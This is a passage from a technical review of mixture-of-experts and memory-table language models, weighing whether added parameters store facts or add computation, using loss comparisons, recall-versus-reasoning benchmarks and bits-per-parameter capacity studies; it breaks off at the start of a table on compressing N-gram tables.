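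How a model chooses among its parameters can greatly affect its loss. *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (Liu, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) compared several selection methods on the same 355-million-parameter base. On text from outside the training sources, Switch routing gave a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) of 16.45, and fixed hashing gave 15.75. The paper's own method, which scores each expert by the average of its *k* vectors and needs no separate router, gave 14.80 for about 1% more FLOPs. The loss under this method was 0.106 nats lower than under Switch routing. A small gain from added parameters may therefore mean only that the selection method is poor.

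#### When the budget is fixed instead

Much of the newer work fixes total training compute, which in FLOPs is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A sparser model can then use fewer FLOPs per token and train on more text. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' fits for a budget of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion. If the 32-expert model has lower loss, some of the improvement comes from the additional text, not just the added parameters.

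Another comparison used models with 1.1 billion total parameters each and equal training compute. Across a range of compute budgets, the models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model, while using 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, respectively. Loss fell without added parameters because the models with experts could train on more tokens, so a lower loss in this kind of comparison is poor evidence about storage.

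Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, also found that the effect of adding parameters depends on what is held fixed. With a fixed training budget and no limit on total size, loss kept falling as sparsity, the share of inactive experts, rose. When they also fixed the total number of parameters, loss fell only up to a certain sparsity, beyond which there was too little computation per token. This best sparsity rose with model size and fell with the training budget.

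Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, extended the range to models with 79 billion total parameters. Their law can also be used to answer the original question, with FLOPs per token and data both fixed:

$$L = e + b\,D^{-\beta} + a\,T^{-\alpha} + c\,A^{-\lambda} + j\,A^{-\delta}\,T^{-\gamma}\,G^{-\eta}$$

*T* is the number of total parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *A* the share of parameters that a token uses, and *G* a measure of how small the experts are. If we add experts without changing the number of active parameters, the term with only *T* falls because the model is larger, but the last two terms rise because it is sparser. With a billion active parameters and *G* = 4, the fitted coefficients imply that loss falls by 0.043 nats when total parameters go from 2 to 4 billion, and by 0.015 nats when they go from 32 to 64 billion. The gains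 diminish, as they did for the Switch Transformer, but loss is still falling when a token uses less than 2% of the model.

In practice, hardware imposes a limit first. For a budget of 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs, Sarkar and colleagues' law favoured the sparsest model in their range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive. But by their estimates of communication and hardware speed, four server nodes could not finish training it in the five days allowed. The best model they could train was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model would reach on the same machines in the same time. This sort of optimum depends on the speed of networks and processors, so it is little evidence of whether further parameters would have held anything useful.

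### Adding fixed vectors

All these experiments added experts, so every gain could have come from the extra functions those experts compute. Cheng and colleagues measured loss in two experiments with Engram tables, where the added parameters are fixed vectors.

In the first experiment, they attached a table to a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion total and 568 million active parameters, then trained the combination on 100 billion tokens. They varied only the number of table entries, from about 258,000 to 10 million. The largest table added about 13 billion parameters. Loss fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of entries, so each doubling lowered it by about as much as the one before. The Switch Transformer's gains had almost vanished after a similar number of doublings.

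In a related experiment on a model of the same size, adding a table with 1.6 billion parameters lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.768. That experiment also added the gate and the rest of the module, so the row sweep better isolates the effect of adding parameters. Some of the sweep's improvement may come from fewer N-grams sharing a row, but that is still a storage effect, because a shared row can't hold the best content for each of its N-grams.

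In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues fixed the total parameters, the active parameters and the training compute, and varied how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and the table. The larger of their two settings had 9.9 billion total and 993 million active parameters. With 99 experts and no table, the loss was 1.7248. Moving about a fifth of the inactive parameters into the table lowered it to 1.7109, but moving more raised it again. With 43 experts and the remaining inactive parameters in the table, the loss was about the same as with 99 experts. The best split was similar at the smaller setting, with 75% to 80% of the inactive parameters in experts.

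The drop of 0.0139 nats is only 0.8% of the loss, but it shows that some parameters can lower loss more by storing fixed vectors than by extending a function. That is hard to explain if added parameters help only by providing specialised computation. Part of the difference could come from the module's fresh signal about recent tokens, which Qu and colleagues found to help even without a trained table.

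Cheng and colleagues interpret the rise in loss on the other side of the U as a sign that memory can't replace computation. They may be right, but an N-gram table is a restricted kind of memory. It retrieves content using only the last two or three tokens, so it can't look up a person named a sentence earlier. Experts might store facts of that kind as well as compute, in which case replacing experts with more table rows would raise the loss. The rise therefore shows a limit of this table, but perhaps not of storage in general.

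Their four larger models allow a comparison of the two kinds of parameters on the same scale. Each model uses 3.8 billion active parameters and was trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | In tables | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 4.1 billion | none | 1.768 |
| Experts only | 26.7 billion | none | 1.634 |
| Experts and table | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 1.622 |
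| Experts and larger table | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 1.610 |

Adding experts lowers the loss by 0.134 nats, and adding the tables lowers it by another 0.024. Storage may account for more than the 0.024, because the experts were added first, when gains are largest, and may store a good deal themselves. Cheng and colleagues also report that the largest model's lead was still growing when training stopped. But we can credit only the 0.024 to fixed content with some confidence.

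### One average, several causes

The model with the 5.7-billion-parameter table needed 46,000 steps to match the loss that the experts-only model reached after 50,000, so its advantage can be stated as 0.012 nats of lower loss or as 8% less training. Stored content, specialised computation and easier training could each explain a drop in loss. The growing gaps between T5 and Switch models make it less likely that easier training explains the whole drop, and the row sweep supports stored content as the explanation for N-gram tables. For experts, the loss does not clearly favour either stored content or specialised computation.

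Loss is an average over tokens, so a fall in loss doesn't show which predictions improved. The Switch Transformer's whole gain of 0.209 nats could come from making every correct token 23% more probable, as a general improvement in skill might do. It could also come from raising the probability of one token in twenty, such as a surname or a date, from 1% to 65% while the other nineteen did not change.

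## Which tasks gain: factual recall or reasoning

If added parameters mainly store content, they should help most with questions that a model can answer only from memory. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is a common test of this kind of recall. Other benchmarks depend less on stored content. SQuAD questions are about a passage supplied with them, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, where the hard part is working out the steps.

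At equal FLOPs per token, a sparse model will probably score slightly higher than a dense one on almost every task, because it has a lower loss. It is hard to judge whether its recall improved more than its reasoning, since a point on TriviaQA isn't equivalent to a point on GSM8K.

Comparing the sparse model with a larger dense model that has the same loss avoids part of this problem, because neither has a general advantage. If added parameters store facts, the sparse model should still score higher on TriviaQA.

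### The Switch Transformer's benchmark scores

Fedus and colleagues fine-tuned their models by training them further on examples of each task. They checked each model every 200 steps and reported its best score on the validation questions.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | T5-Base, Switch-Base | T5-Large, Switch-Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Recall | 24.5, 30.7 | 29.5, 36.9 |
| Natural Questions | Recall | 25.8, 26.8 | 27.6, 29.5 |
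| WebQuestions | Recall | 26.6, 27.4 | 27.7, 31.3 |
| SQuAD | Answers from a supplied passage | 85.5, 87.2 | 88.1, 88.6 |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly reading and inference | 75.1, 79.5 | 82.7, 84.7 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 66.6, 73.3 | 79.1, 83.0 |
| ANLI | Whether a statement follows from a text | 51.8, 54.0 | 56.6, 58.6 |
| ARC Easy | School science | 56.7, 61.3 | 68.8, 66.0 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 35.5, 32.8 | 35.5, 35.5 |

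TriviaQA rose by 6.2 points at the smaller size and 7.4 at the larger, as expected if the added parameters store training information. But the other two recall benchmarks rose by only 0.8 to 3.6 points, and Winogrande gained more than TriviaQA at the smaller size. The three recall benchmarks gained an average of 2.7 points at that size, compared with 4.4 for SuperGLUE, Winogrande and ANLI. At the larger size, the recall benchmarks gained more, averaging 4.3 points compared with 2.6 for the others. The results beyond TriviaQA are considerable evidence that the added parameters also helped with things other than recall.

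The drop on ARC Challenge is only weak evidence that experts don't help with reasoning. The validation set has just 299 questions, and Switch-Base answered eight fewer correctly than T5-Base, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The difference between recall and reasoning is clearer in the largest models. Switch-XXL, with 395 billion parameters, beat the earlier T5-XXL results on all three recall benchmarks, including 47.5 against 42.9 on TriviaQA, but scored lower on SuperGLUE, with 87.5 against 89.3. It had trained on only about half as much text as T5-XXL, which makes its recall scores more impressive and its SuperGLUE score harder to interpret. ANLI, a reasoning benchmark, is an exception, because Switch-XXL scored 65.7 and the previous best from any model was 49.4.

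Fedus and colleagues also trained Switch-C, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, four times as many as Switch-XXL, but does about a seventh of the arithmetic per sequence. Switch-C scored 87.7 on SQuAD, against 89.6 for Switch-XXL. SQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so extra stored content has limited use, and Switch-C may have lacked the computation to process the passage well. Switch-XXL also had a slightly lower loss after 500,000 steps (1.008 against 1.043), so it may have been the better model overall.

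In an appendix, Fedus and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss. At a given loss, Switch models did better than dense models on TriviaQA, but dense models often did better on SuperGLUE, particularly at the largest sizes. This pattern is expected if the added parameters store training information, and the efficiency explanation can't easily account for it. However, the plots contain few models, and Fedus and colleagues caution that confirming the pattern would take more statistics, which were too expensive to collect.

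### What experts can and can't do in a one-layer model

Jelassi and colleagues studied the contrast in theory before they tested it on language models. Their theorem about arbitrary yes-or-no labels, from the first section, concerns *n* random input sequences of vectors with *m* numbers each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the parameters needed to reproduce all the labels are:

| | Active | Total |
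| --- | --- | --- |
| One-layer mixture with *K* experts | *n*/*K* + *Km* | *n* + *Km* |
| Dense model | at least *n* | at least *n* |

The proof builds a router that uses only the signs of a few numbers in the input. With 128 experts, seven signs are enough, because they have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations. Since the inputs are random, each expert gets about *n*/*K* of them and has to fit only their labels. The *Km* term comes from the router, which has one vector of length *m* per expert and compares every input with all of these vectors.

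With a million examples, *m* = 100 and 100 experts, each expert needs about 10,000 parameters and the router needs another 10,000. The mixture therefore uses about 20,000 active parameters, while a dense model needs about a million. The mixture has 1.01 million parameters in total, so it saves computation but not space. Adding more experts wouldn't reduce the active parameters further, because the router would grow by more than each expert shrinks.

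These numbers leave out logarithmic factors, so they illustrate how the requirement grows, not what a real model of this size would need. The proof multiplies each expert's share by roughly 4 log<sup>4</sup> *m*, which is more than 1,600 here even with natural logarithms. With that factor included, the theorem guarantees only that about 17 million active parameters are enough, which is more than the dense figure. It guarantees a saving only for much larger *n*.

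Jelassi and colleagues' other theorem concerns a graph, a set of points (vertices) with edges joining some of them. The problem is to decide whether any vertex has an edge to both a fixed start and a fixed end. A one-layer transformer reads the list of edges, and attention condenses it into a single vector, from which the rest of the model computes the answer. That vector has to carry enough information about the neighbours of the start and of the end to reveal an overlap. Jelassi and colleagues adapt a known result about two people who each hold a list and must find out whether the lists share an item. It implies

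$$mH = \Omega\!\left(\frac{|V|}{\log N}\right)$$

Here *m* is the model's width (the length of its hidden state), *H* is the number of attention heads, |*V*| is the number of vertices and *N* is the length of the input. The symbol Ω means that the left side must grow at least in proportion to the right. The router and experts process the vector that attention produces, so adding experts cannot recover information that attention left out.

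A dense transformer of width |*V*| can solve the problem by giving each vertex its own entry in the vector. Attention averages over the edges, so a vertex joined to both ends gets twice the value of a vertex joined to only one. For the same total number of parameters, a dense model can be about √*K* times as wide as a mixture with *K* experts. Once *K* exceeds roughly (log *N*)<sup>2</sup>, the mixture is too narrow to solve the problem, while the dense model is still wide enough.

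The proof makes no assumption about what follows attention, so it applies equally to a narrow dense model with an enormous feed-forward layer and doesn't show that experts can't reason. It also depends on the model having only one layer. With two, the first could match each edge at the start with the corresponding edge at the end, and the second would only have to check whether any match exists. Language models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the theorem gives a reason to expect that width matters, but no estimate of how much in practice.

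### Phone numbers and shortest paths

The matching experiments used 12-layer models trained from scratch. In the first, Jelassi and colleagues generated phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries, each pairing a random five-letter name with a random eight-digit number. They trained a model on a phone book, then tested whether it could give the full numbers for 1,000 names from that book. They scored each model by the largest phone book on which it got more than 90% of the numbers right.

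This size rose with the total number of parameters. Mixtures of experts matched dense models with the same total, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts per token. One mixture with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. Ordinary training found parameter values that work, which is significant because the theorem showed only that such values exist.

In the second experiment, models trained on a million graphs and then had to find the shortest path between two vertices in new 50-vertex graphs. Adding experts didn't consistently improve accuracy, but wider models did better. Active parameters predicted the results much better than total parameters.

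All the models used two experts per token and had the same depth, so the only way to give them more active parameters was to make them wider. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of width from that of FLOPs per token. It also tested only one graph problem, which can't represent reasoning in general. A proof in algebra or a question about a character's motives may depend on different abilities, some of which might well benefit from more experts.

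### The same contrast in trained language models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens each. They trained one set of models on web text, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and the other on mathematics. They grouped the benchmarks into world knowledge (five, including TriviaQA), commonsense (nine, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description) and mathematics (five, including GSM8K).

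On world knowledge, mixtures of experts roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters, while using far fewer parameters per token. They did worse than those dense models on commonsense and mathematics. But the dense models do many times more arithmetic per token, so it would be surprising if the mixtures matched them on every kind of task. The match on world knowledge is therefore more informative than the weaker results on commonsense and mathematics.

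Comparing models at equal loss addresses our question more directly. When Jelassi and colleagues matched models by perplexity on held-out text, the mixture-of-experts models consistently did better than the dense models on world knowledge and about the same on commonsense and mathematics. The world knowledge result agrees with Fedus and colleagues' appendix on recall, despite differences in architecture and training text. The reasoning results agree less well, since Fedus and colleagues' largest dense models were ahead at equal loss. Both papers' results still contradict the idea that added parameters only speed up training.

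The training text included three copies of the training questions from the benchmarks later used to test the models. A model could therefore have answered some TriviaQA questions by recalling similar training questions rather than anything from Wikipedia. This would still be a form of storage, but a less useful one. The training questions for the commonsense benchmarks were also included three times, so familiarity with the question format is unlikely to explain why only recall benefited.

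Jelassi and colleagues also tested for memorisation in mathematics. They picked 6,319 problems from the models' training text, some similar to GSM8K and others to the harder MATH benchmark, and compared the models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on the benchmarks' test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between the two was larger for mixtures of experts than for dense models. The mixtures of experts had apparently learned more that was specific to the training problems and less that carried over to new ones.

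Each model made only one pass over OpenMathInstruct, the dataset with these problems, but may have seen the same problem several times because the dataset contains many solutions to the same problems. The result could come from a model that stores worked solutions or from one that has learned narrow methods for familiar kinds of problem.

### When more experts make arithmetic worse

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can hurt performance. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and used 2 to 16 for each token.

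With the width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts always lowered the training loss. As the loss fell, accuracy on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose. Accuracy on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems, rose at first and then fell. A model could therefore predict text better than another with the same FLOPs per token and still be worse at arithmetic problems.

The point at which the decline began depended on the number of active parameters. More experts helped on all four benchmarks when models had few active parameters, but denser designs did better on mathematics when models had many. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token solved more of the mathematics problems, which suggests that computation per token helps reasoning in a way the loss doesn't reflect.

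Nakamura and colleagues relate these results to the number of training tokens per total parameter. Recall kept improving as this ratio fell with larger models trained on the same text. Accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks was highest at around 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest the reason is that spreading the text over more experts leaves each one short of data. With 8 experts and 2 active, each expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens; with 256 experts, each processes about 1 billion. Storing a fact may take only a few examples, and more experts provide more room for facts. A method for solving problems has to work for new numbers and wordings, so an expert may need many varied examples before it learns the method rather than the individual cases. The explanation is plausible, but they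 offer it as an intuition and didn't measure what individual experts had learned.

The raw amount of text can't be what matters either. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on a trillion tokens, mostly general web text, its TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores rose substantially, but its mathematics scores improved only slightly, which they attribute to a shortage of good mathematical text. They also note that larger training corpora might favour sparser models even for reasoning, so the figure of 20 tokens per parameter may not apply to commercial models.

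#### Why further training didn't remove the pattern

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, often with reinforcement learning, which might fix a weakness in the original model. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a method in which the model tries each problem several times (five here) and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. They also had models without this extra training answer each GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised accuracy overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer.

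Their experiments don't establish why, but one likely reason is that both methods depend on what the model can already do. If all five attempts at a problem fail equally, none is above average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A majority vote is right only if the correct answer is the most common one.

The pattern varied somewhat. With more attempts, the decline eased in models with 8 active experts but worsened in those with 2. After the researchers removed GSM8K-like problems from the original training text, the decline remained before reinforcement learning, but some of the trends seen after reinforcement learning changed.

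#### Overfitting as another explanation

Sparse models may also lose on reasoning because they overfit, fitting their training text at the expense of new text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed number of tokens but varied how much of the text was unique. Mixtures of experts began to perform worse when trained on the same text 4 times, while the smallest dense models showed little damage at 8 repetitions. At 32 repetitions, the dense models had overtaken the mixtures. The effect depended on total parameters, not active ones.

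Storage would explain this, since a model with more parameters can keep more of the specific passages it has seen. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, greatly reduced the damage. With enough dropout, the mixtures still outperformed dense models at 64 repetitions. So at least some of the weakness of sparse models comes from how they are trained, rather than being an unavoidable result of low computation per token.

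Repeated training data affects some of the evidence on reasoning more than the rest. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their main experiment with program code and again found that denser models did better once they had many active parameters. But they trained the code models on the same Python text four times, the point at which Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models begin to do worse. Jelassi and colleagues trained their models for up to 15 passes over the graphs in their shortest-path experiment. Overfitting to repeated text is a weaker explanation for Nakamura and colleagues' mathematics results, because they drew most of the mathematics text from a larger collection without repeating it.

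Ordinary training settings can produce a similar split between recall and reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that lower learning rates and smaller initial parameter values gave better reasoning at the same training loss, while recall hardly changed. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ in reasoning even if they have the same number of parameters. Jelassi and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their pre-trained models. If that rate suited the dense models better than the sparse ones, or the reverse, their results on commonsense and mathematics could be somewhat off, though their result on recall is less likely to be affected.

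### Adding memory, or adding passes

If storage explains the gains in recall, designs that work more like a memory should also improve recall. Berges and colleagues found that their memory layers outperformed mixture-of-experts models with the same computation and total parameters, with especially large gains on factual tasks. This is more direct evidence of stored facts than an equal gain from mixture-of-experts models would be.

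Mixture of Word Experts, a 2023 design by dos Santos, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, uses a fixed vocabulary to assign words to experts. A word such as "Wales" always reaches the same expert, so facts about Wales could naturally be stored there. The design outperformed ordinary mixtures of experts on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, though, as with other experts, some of the gain could come from computation rather than stored facts.

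Cheng and colleagues' N-gram tables raised scores on some reasoning benchmarks more than on knowledge benchmarks. This is more consistent with the tables storing intermediate results than with them storing facts.

Looped models make the opposite change, adding computation without adding parameters, by running the same layers several times for each token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares repeating layers with adding experts, at equal training compute, on 14 benchmarks. The gains from repetition tended to be larger on the reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K and BBH (a collection of difficult language and logic problems). With a budget of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs, a model with 0.3 billion active parameters that ran its layers at least four times did as well on reasoning as an unlooped model with 0.6 billion.

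Adding experts at fixed computation favoured recall in the equal-loss comparisons, and adding computation at fixed parameters favours reasoning. These results support a division between the two kinds of task, but it is a matter of degree, because adding experts also improved overall performance enough to match models with about three times as many active parameters.

*MobileMoE* (2026) reports a related result for small models meant to run on phones and similar devices. Compared with dense models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, two mixture-of-experts models had their largest advantage on knowledge and reading comprehension. But the models came from several developers who used different training text and methods, and any of those differences could explain the result. The reading benchmarks, BoolQ and DROP, supply a passage with each question, so we wouldn't expect an advantage on them if the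 extra parameters only stored facts.

### Most benchmarks mix recall with reasoning

The HellaSwag benchmark doesn't fit neatly into either category. Jelassi and colleagues count it as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation. Each question describes an everyday activity, and the model has to predict what happens next. It could do this from a general understanding of the activity or from having seen many similar descriptions. If researchers classify the benchmark after seeing that more experts improve its scores, using it to test which kind of task gains from experts is circular.

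Other benchmarks also mix recall with reasoning. A science question in ARC may require a fact about photosynthesis and an inference from it. Jelassi and colleagues count HotpotQA as world knowledge, but its questions require combining two or more facts. Even a GSM8K problem can depend on the number of days in a week, although nearly any model will have stored that fact.

A gain on TriviaQA doesn't have to come from stored facts. The model also has to understand the question, which may contain several clues, and give the answer in the expected form, and better language skills could help with both. The comparisons at equal loss make this less likely to be the main cause, since better general skills should have raised scores on the other benchmarks too. Switch-Base's gain of 4.4 points on SuperGLUE could reflect better reading, but it could also come from word meanings and background knowledge,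 which help with reading and which the model may store.

A stronger test would sort recall questions by how often the answer occurs in the training text. Added parameters should help little with the capital of France, which a small dense model has probably already stored, and much more with the birthplace of a minor painter. An average over all of TriviaQA hides that difference. The phone-book task avoids the problem because a model that gives the right eight random digits must have stored them.

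## Counting the bits that added parameters can hold

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A random eight-digit number, like those in Jelassi and colleagues' phone books, carries log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 26.6 bits. If researchers invent all the facts in a training text, they can similarly calculate how much information there is to store, and then work out how much of it a model has stored.

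### From invented facts to bits

A fact drawn at random from *D* equally likely values carries log<sub>2</sub> *D* bits. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) uses this formula to count what a model recalls about invented people, who have six attributes each, totaling 33.39 bits per person. An attribute adds all its bits to the count if the model gives it exactly on at least four of five biography templates, and none otherwise. A model that has narrowed a birth city from 200 possibilities to 2 has learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits, but it may score zero for that attribute.

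Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, count partial knowledge too, by using the loss. They generated biographies of invented people. Each name comes from 160 million possibilities. A person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun have about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible combinations, which makes 47.6 bits. For *N* people, the number of bits a model has learned is

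$$N\left(\log_2 N_0 - \frac{\ell_{\text{name}}}{\ln 2}\right) + N\left(\log_2 S_0 - \frac{\ell_{\text{facts}}}{\ln 2}\right)$$

*N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of possible names, and *S*<sub>0</sub> is the number of possible combinations of facts. Each ℓ is the model's loss in nats, summed over the tokens of the name or the facts (excluding filler such as "was born on") and averaged over people. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits.

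With a million people, a perfect model has no loss on the facts, so it stores all 47.6 bits for each person. It can't predict whose biography comes next, but it can learn the list of names and give each a probability of one in a million instead of one in 160 million. That adds 7.3 bits per person, for a total of about 55 million bits.

Apart from some small terms, this is a lower bound on what the parameters hold. Training one model on one dataset isn't enough to find the capacity, because a large model can learn every fact in a small dataset and still have room for more. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore varied the number of people from 10,000 to 10 million and the model size from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and looked for the highest ratio of bits to parameters.

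When training stated each fact 1,000 times, though not necessarily in the same words, peak storage was consistently above 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak was at least 1 bit per parameter. The 2-bit figure hardly depended on the model's design. Even a GPT-2 without feed-forward layers came close to it at 1,000 exposures, so attention can store facts as well.

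The count doesn't measure whether a model can use what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by fine-tuning models on questions about half the people and testing them on questions about the other half. The models could answer most of these questions, so the bits represent facts they can recall. This ability depended on training with varied wording. Models that saw a single fixed biography of each person stored nearly as many bits, but in earlier work by the same researchers, models trained this way could answer almost no questions.

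### What a model with 32 experts can hold

For their mixture of experts, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 smaller experts and sent each token to one of them. If the hidden state has *d* numbers, each expert has 2*d*<sup>2</sup> parameters, so a block has 64*d*<sup>2</sup> in its experts and 4*d*<sup>2</sup> in attention, or 68*d*<sup>2</sup> in all. Each token uses one expert and the attention parameters, which together have 6*d*<sup>2</sup> parameters, or 8.8% of the total.

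The bits per total parameter were 1.3-fold lower than in a dense model at 1,000 exposures and 1.5-fold lower at 100. If capacity depended on active parameters, they would have been about 11-fold lower.

A dense GPT-2 block of the same width has 12*d*<sup>2</sup> parameters and uses all of them for every token. The mixture has 5.7 times as many parameters in its blocks and uses half as many per token. After the 1.3-fold reduction, it can hold about 4.4 times as many bits. This is strong evidence that added experts can store facts without added computation. But the models had 32 experts and were trained only on biographies, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 384 routed experts per layer and was trained on far more varied text, so the 1.3-fold reduction may not apply to it.

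Suppose each of a million invented people has one 16-bit fact, such as a code drawn from 65,536 possibilities, and the question supplies the person's name. Together, the facts carry 16 million bits.

| Exposures per fact | Dense model | Mixture, total | Mixture, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8 million | 10.4 million | 0.9 million |
| 100 | 16 million | 24 million | 2.1 million |

The 1.5-fold reduction comes from the 100-exposure experiments, where a dense model holds only 1 bit per parameter. Applying it to the 2-bit figure would give 12 million total parameters, but that estimate would combine results from two lengths of training.

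Released models show a similar dependence on total size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares factual recall across 41 mixtures of experts. The logarithm of total parameters accounts for 67% of the variation in their scores, and the logarithm of active parameters accounts for 41%. At equal total size, the mixtures scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than dense models. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the developers used different training data, and larger models may also be newer or better trained.

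### Why estimates run from half a bit to almost four

In ordinary text, a model may predict a sentence well because it saw that sentence in training or because it knows the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the text. For real text they used a model trained on a much larger collection. The memorised part of a passage *x* is

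$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

A passage with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to encode. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference and 150 with the model, the model has memorised 50 bits of it. If it takes 210 bits with the model, the count is zero. Continuing "41, 42, 43" therefore doesn't count as memorisation, because the reference can do it equally well.

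The method also counts a widely known fact as generalisation if the reference model predicts it, even though the smaller model must have stored it. One example is predicting "Paris" after "the capital of France is". On real text, a model can therefore score low on this measure and still have stored many facts.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which removed any chance to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. The correct reference for such data gives every token the same probability. As the number of sequences grew, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the size of each number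 raised the limit by only 9%.

Why is this higher than 2? Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate from quantisation, which means storing a trained model's numbers with fewer bits each. But Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from losses, and used quantisation only to check that capacity survived at 8 bits per parameter. (At 4 bits it fell to 0.7.)

The difference in task is a likelier reason. To learn biographies, a model has to recognise a name, connect it to several facts in any order, and produce English sentences. The parameters used for this add nothing to the measured number of bits, whereas every token in a random sequence counts towards it. Neither paper ran both tests on the same models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the difference in task explains.

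Other tests have given lower figures. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, some far more often than others, and estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The rarest sequence appeared only about 40 times in the training of their 12-layer models, which may have kept the estimate low. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and reports 0.78 bits per parameter.

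| Work | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies in English | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |

In all four, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This matters more for the question of added parameters than the exact number of bits per parameter, which depends on the task and the training.

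Size also affects how quickly a model memorises. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence of random bits, even though it had no structure to exploit. When the researchers replaced all the sequences partway through training, the models learned the new ones much faster than they had learned the originals. Added parameters might therefore help with rare facts by reducing the repetition needed to learn them, as well as by providing room to store them. These were dense models, however, and an expert trained on only a small part of the text might not benefit in the same way.

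#### A small transformer with a large table

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, appear to contradict the proportional relationship. They trained one-layer models on random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, with one token per entity. The minimum width needed to learn all the facts grew only logarithmically with their number.

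But every entity also needs a vector in the model's token table, so the table grew with the dataset. For 49,920 facts, the model had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside it. The facts contain about 700,000 bits. The parameters outside the table would have to store 152 bits each to hold them all, but a 32-bit number can store at most 32. Nearly all the information must therefore be in the table. Averaged over all the parameters, the facts take up about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

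So a table of learned vectors can hold about as much information per parameter as an ordinary transformer. This result may not carry over to N-gram tables, where many N-grams can hash to the same row. Here, each entity has its own vector, and the model uses each vector both to read a token and to predict it.

The result also depended heavily on training. Basareh and colleagues showed their models every fact up to 40,000 times and searched widely for good settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per update, the models needed far more parameters. A measured capacity is therefore the most that one training method achieved, and a better method might achieve more.

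### N-gram tables at two bits per number

The biography method doesn't work on the tables in released models, because nobody counted the facts in them in advance. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) instead tested how coarsely they could compress the tables of three models before performance dropped, leaving everything else unchanged.

Their method stores each row as a code with two bits per number, plus one 16-bit scale that restores the row's original length, so a row of 256 numbers takes 528 bits. The method shrank DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables from 203 gigabytes to 51. The researchers also tried 1.5 bits per number and, in a separate test, made every lookup return zeros to remove the tables' contribution.

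| Model and test | Original | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | No table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
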